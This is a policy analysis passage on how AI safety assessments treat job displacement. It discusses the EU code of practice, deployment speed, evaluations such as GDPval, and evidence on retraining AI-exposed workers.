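The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 gives economic harm a limited place in safety assessments. Companies that sign it agree to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Job losses are not on this list. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, as the law defines them, and the code's examples include risks to economic security and risks from concentrated power. A company could therefore decide that mass displacement of workers is a systemic risk, but the code does not require that conclusion.

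The Singapore Consensus covers technical research but not policy research. Casper and Mindermann mention labour, inequality and market concentration as effects that researchers could study in field tests. They list priorities for seven policy areas, none of which deals with job losses. One is called "AI agents in the economy", but it concerns agents that make mistakes or that attackers take over.

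That section also shows how the two goals can conflict. Casper and Mindermann describe poor reliability and security as major obstacles to the use of agents, and argue that improving them would help innovation. If they are right, successful safety research will speed up adoption. An employer who does not trust an agent with customers' accounts today may replace staff with it once researchers have made it dependable. An assessment that covers both safety and jobs can include these job losses, while one limited to technical safety would count the dependable agent purely as a success.

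### Which safety tools could protect jobs

Even if effects on jobs belong in a safety assessment, the usual methods for managing AI risks may not help much. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests, watch how people use it and sometimes delay its release. Each of these methods works less well when the harm comes from customers using the model as intended.

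OpenAI's 2025 test GDPval measures how well AI does real work, using tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare the AI's output with the work of an experienced professional, without knowing which is which. Such tests can indicate which occupations to watch, but Bengio and colleagues caution that they may not reliably predict changes in employment or pay. There is also no obvious point at which a developer should stop. Developers can block answers that explain how to build a weapon, but a model's ability to do an accountant's work is a reason to sell it.

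After releasing a model, companies look for misuse by searching for suspicious requests. This method cannot detect job displacement, because a single request to translate a brochure is harmless and only millions of them together threaten an occupation. To detect displacement, researchers would have to link AI use to records of jobs and pay. Bengio and colleagues report that the share of American workers who use general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025, but data connecting such use to employment are scarce. The United Nations Panel wants statistical offices to have access to developers' data. Providing that access is probably the most useful contribution AI companies could make, though it would show the harm without preventing it.

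Slower deployment of AI would help some workers a great deal. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people, 50 of whom leave each year to retire or do something else, and AI halves the number that employers need. If the change takes two years, 100 people leave anyway and employers dismiss another 400. If it takes ten years, employers need not dismiss anybody, but they leave 500 vacancies unfilled, so the harm shifts from current workers to young people who want to enter the occupation.

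AI developers are unlikely to provide that much time. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones. A company that held back a model to protect jobs would give workers about a year at most before anyone could download a similar one.

The evidence for this measure is also thin. To support the proposals for slower deployment and for AI that complements workers, Bengio and colleagues cite a 2019 OpenAI paper about how to release language models and an essay by Acemoglu and Restrepo on "the wrong kind of AI". Neither tested whether a slower release saves jobs. Lehr and Restrepo's *Optimal Gradualism* (2022), which Bengio and colleagues cite elsewhere in the section, makes a theoretical case for temporary taxes that slow automation while workers adjust. A tax is a tool for finance ministries, and it could last much longer than one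 company's delay.

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI built to imitate people weakens workers' bargaining power, and that developers should instead build tools that let people do new things. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb replied in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's skill can augment someone else, as satellite navigation did for new taxi drivers.

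If their reply is right, steering AI development is difficult, because a developer cannot tell from a system's design alone who will gain. Bengio and colleagues agree that it is often hard to predict whether a system will displace workers or complement them. Governments can still influence whether employers automate, though less precisely. A country that taxes wages heavily and software lightly, for example, gives employers a reason to automate even where a person would do the job equally well.

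### What retraining can achieve

Retraining is the remedy politicians mention most often, but the assessments are cautious about it. The 2025 Report found limited evidence that it works and warned that AI may change the skills employers want too quickly for courses to keep up. A year later, Bengio and colleagues described the results of retraining as mixed and cited two American studies.

The older study, by McConnell, Fortson and colleagues (2016), is a randomised trial of federal programmes for job seekers. People who could get individual help from an employment adviser earned more than people who were offered only basic services. Offering paid training on top of that help had not raised earnings after 15 months. Many participants had spent part of that time in class, so it was too early to judge the training fully, but the results suggest that talking to an adviser can raise earnings more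 at first than a course that costs much more.

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues report more encouraging results in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025). They used records of more than 1.6 million periods of training in American public programmes from 2012 to 2023, and compared trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. Training raised the earnings of workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, but by about 25% less than it did for workers from less exposed occupations. Those who trained for work that uses AI heavily gained 29% less than those who chose more general training.

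That last result is a reason to be cautious about the popular advice to "learn AI", though it may be out of date, because most of the records predate employers' use of chatbots. The gains were concentrated in the most recent years, when employers were short of staff and more willing to hire people with a new certificate. If AI displaced workers in many occupations at once, they would be looking for jobs in a much weaker market, and retraining would probably help them less.

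Neither study compared trainees with a randomly chosen group of workers displaced by AI, so nobody knows how well retraining would work for them. Governments can still reasonably offer retraining, but relying on it alone would be unwise.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The evidence dilemma applies to jobs, but it is less severe than for a pandemic, where a government that waits too long to prevent a biological attack cannot undo the deaths. If it waits too long to help displaced workers, it can still pay benefits and fund training, though it cannot give them back the years they lost.

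Waiting can still mean that help comes too late. The first payroll estimates of a gap for young Americans used data up to July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Someone who was 22 and looking for a first job when the chatbot appeared was about 25 by then. Even a government that acted on the day the estimates were published would have been too late to help that person enter the labour market.

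Acting early is also easier to justify for some policies than for others. Better statistics and good unemployment insurance are useful even if AI turns out to have little effect, because recessions and other technologies also put people out of work. A heavy tax on AI could do real damage if the feared job losses never came, since it would discourage tools that make workers more productive. Governments therefore have more reason to start with policies that are useful either way when the evidence is weak.

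Bengio and colleagues add that policy has to adapt to new evidence and still give companies and workers enough certainty to plan. One way to do both is to write the conditions for a change in policy into law in advance. For example, support for job seekers could rise automatically if employment in certain occupations falls by a set amount. Everyone would know the rule, and the government could act without first settling how much of the fall AI had caused.

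The choice of measure would matter a lot. A rule based on unemployment claims would have responded poorly to the drop in junior hiring, because people who have never had a job usually cannot claim.
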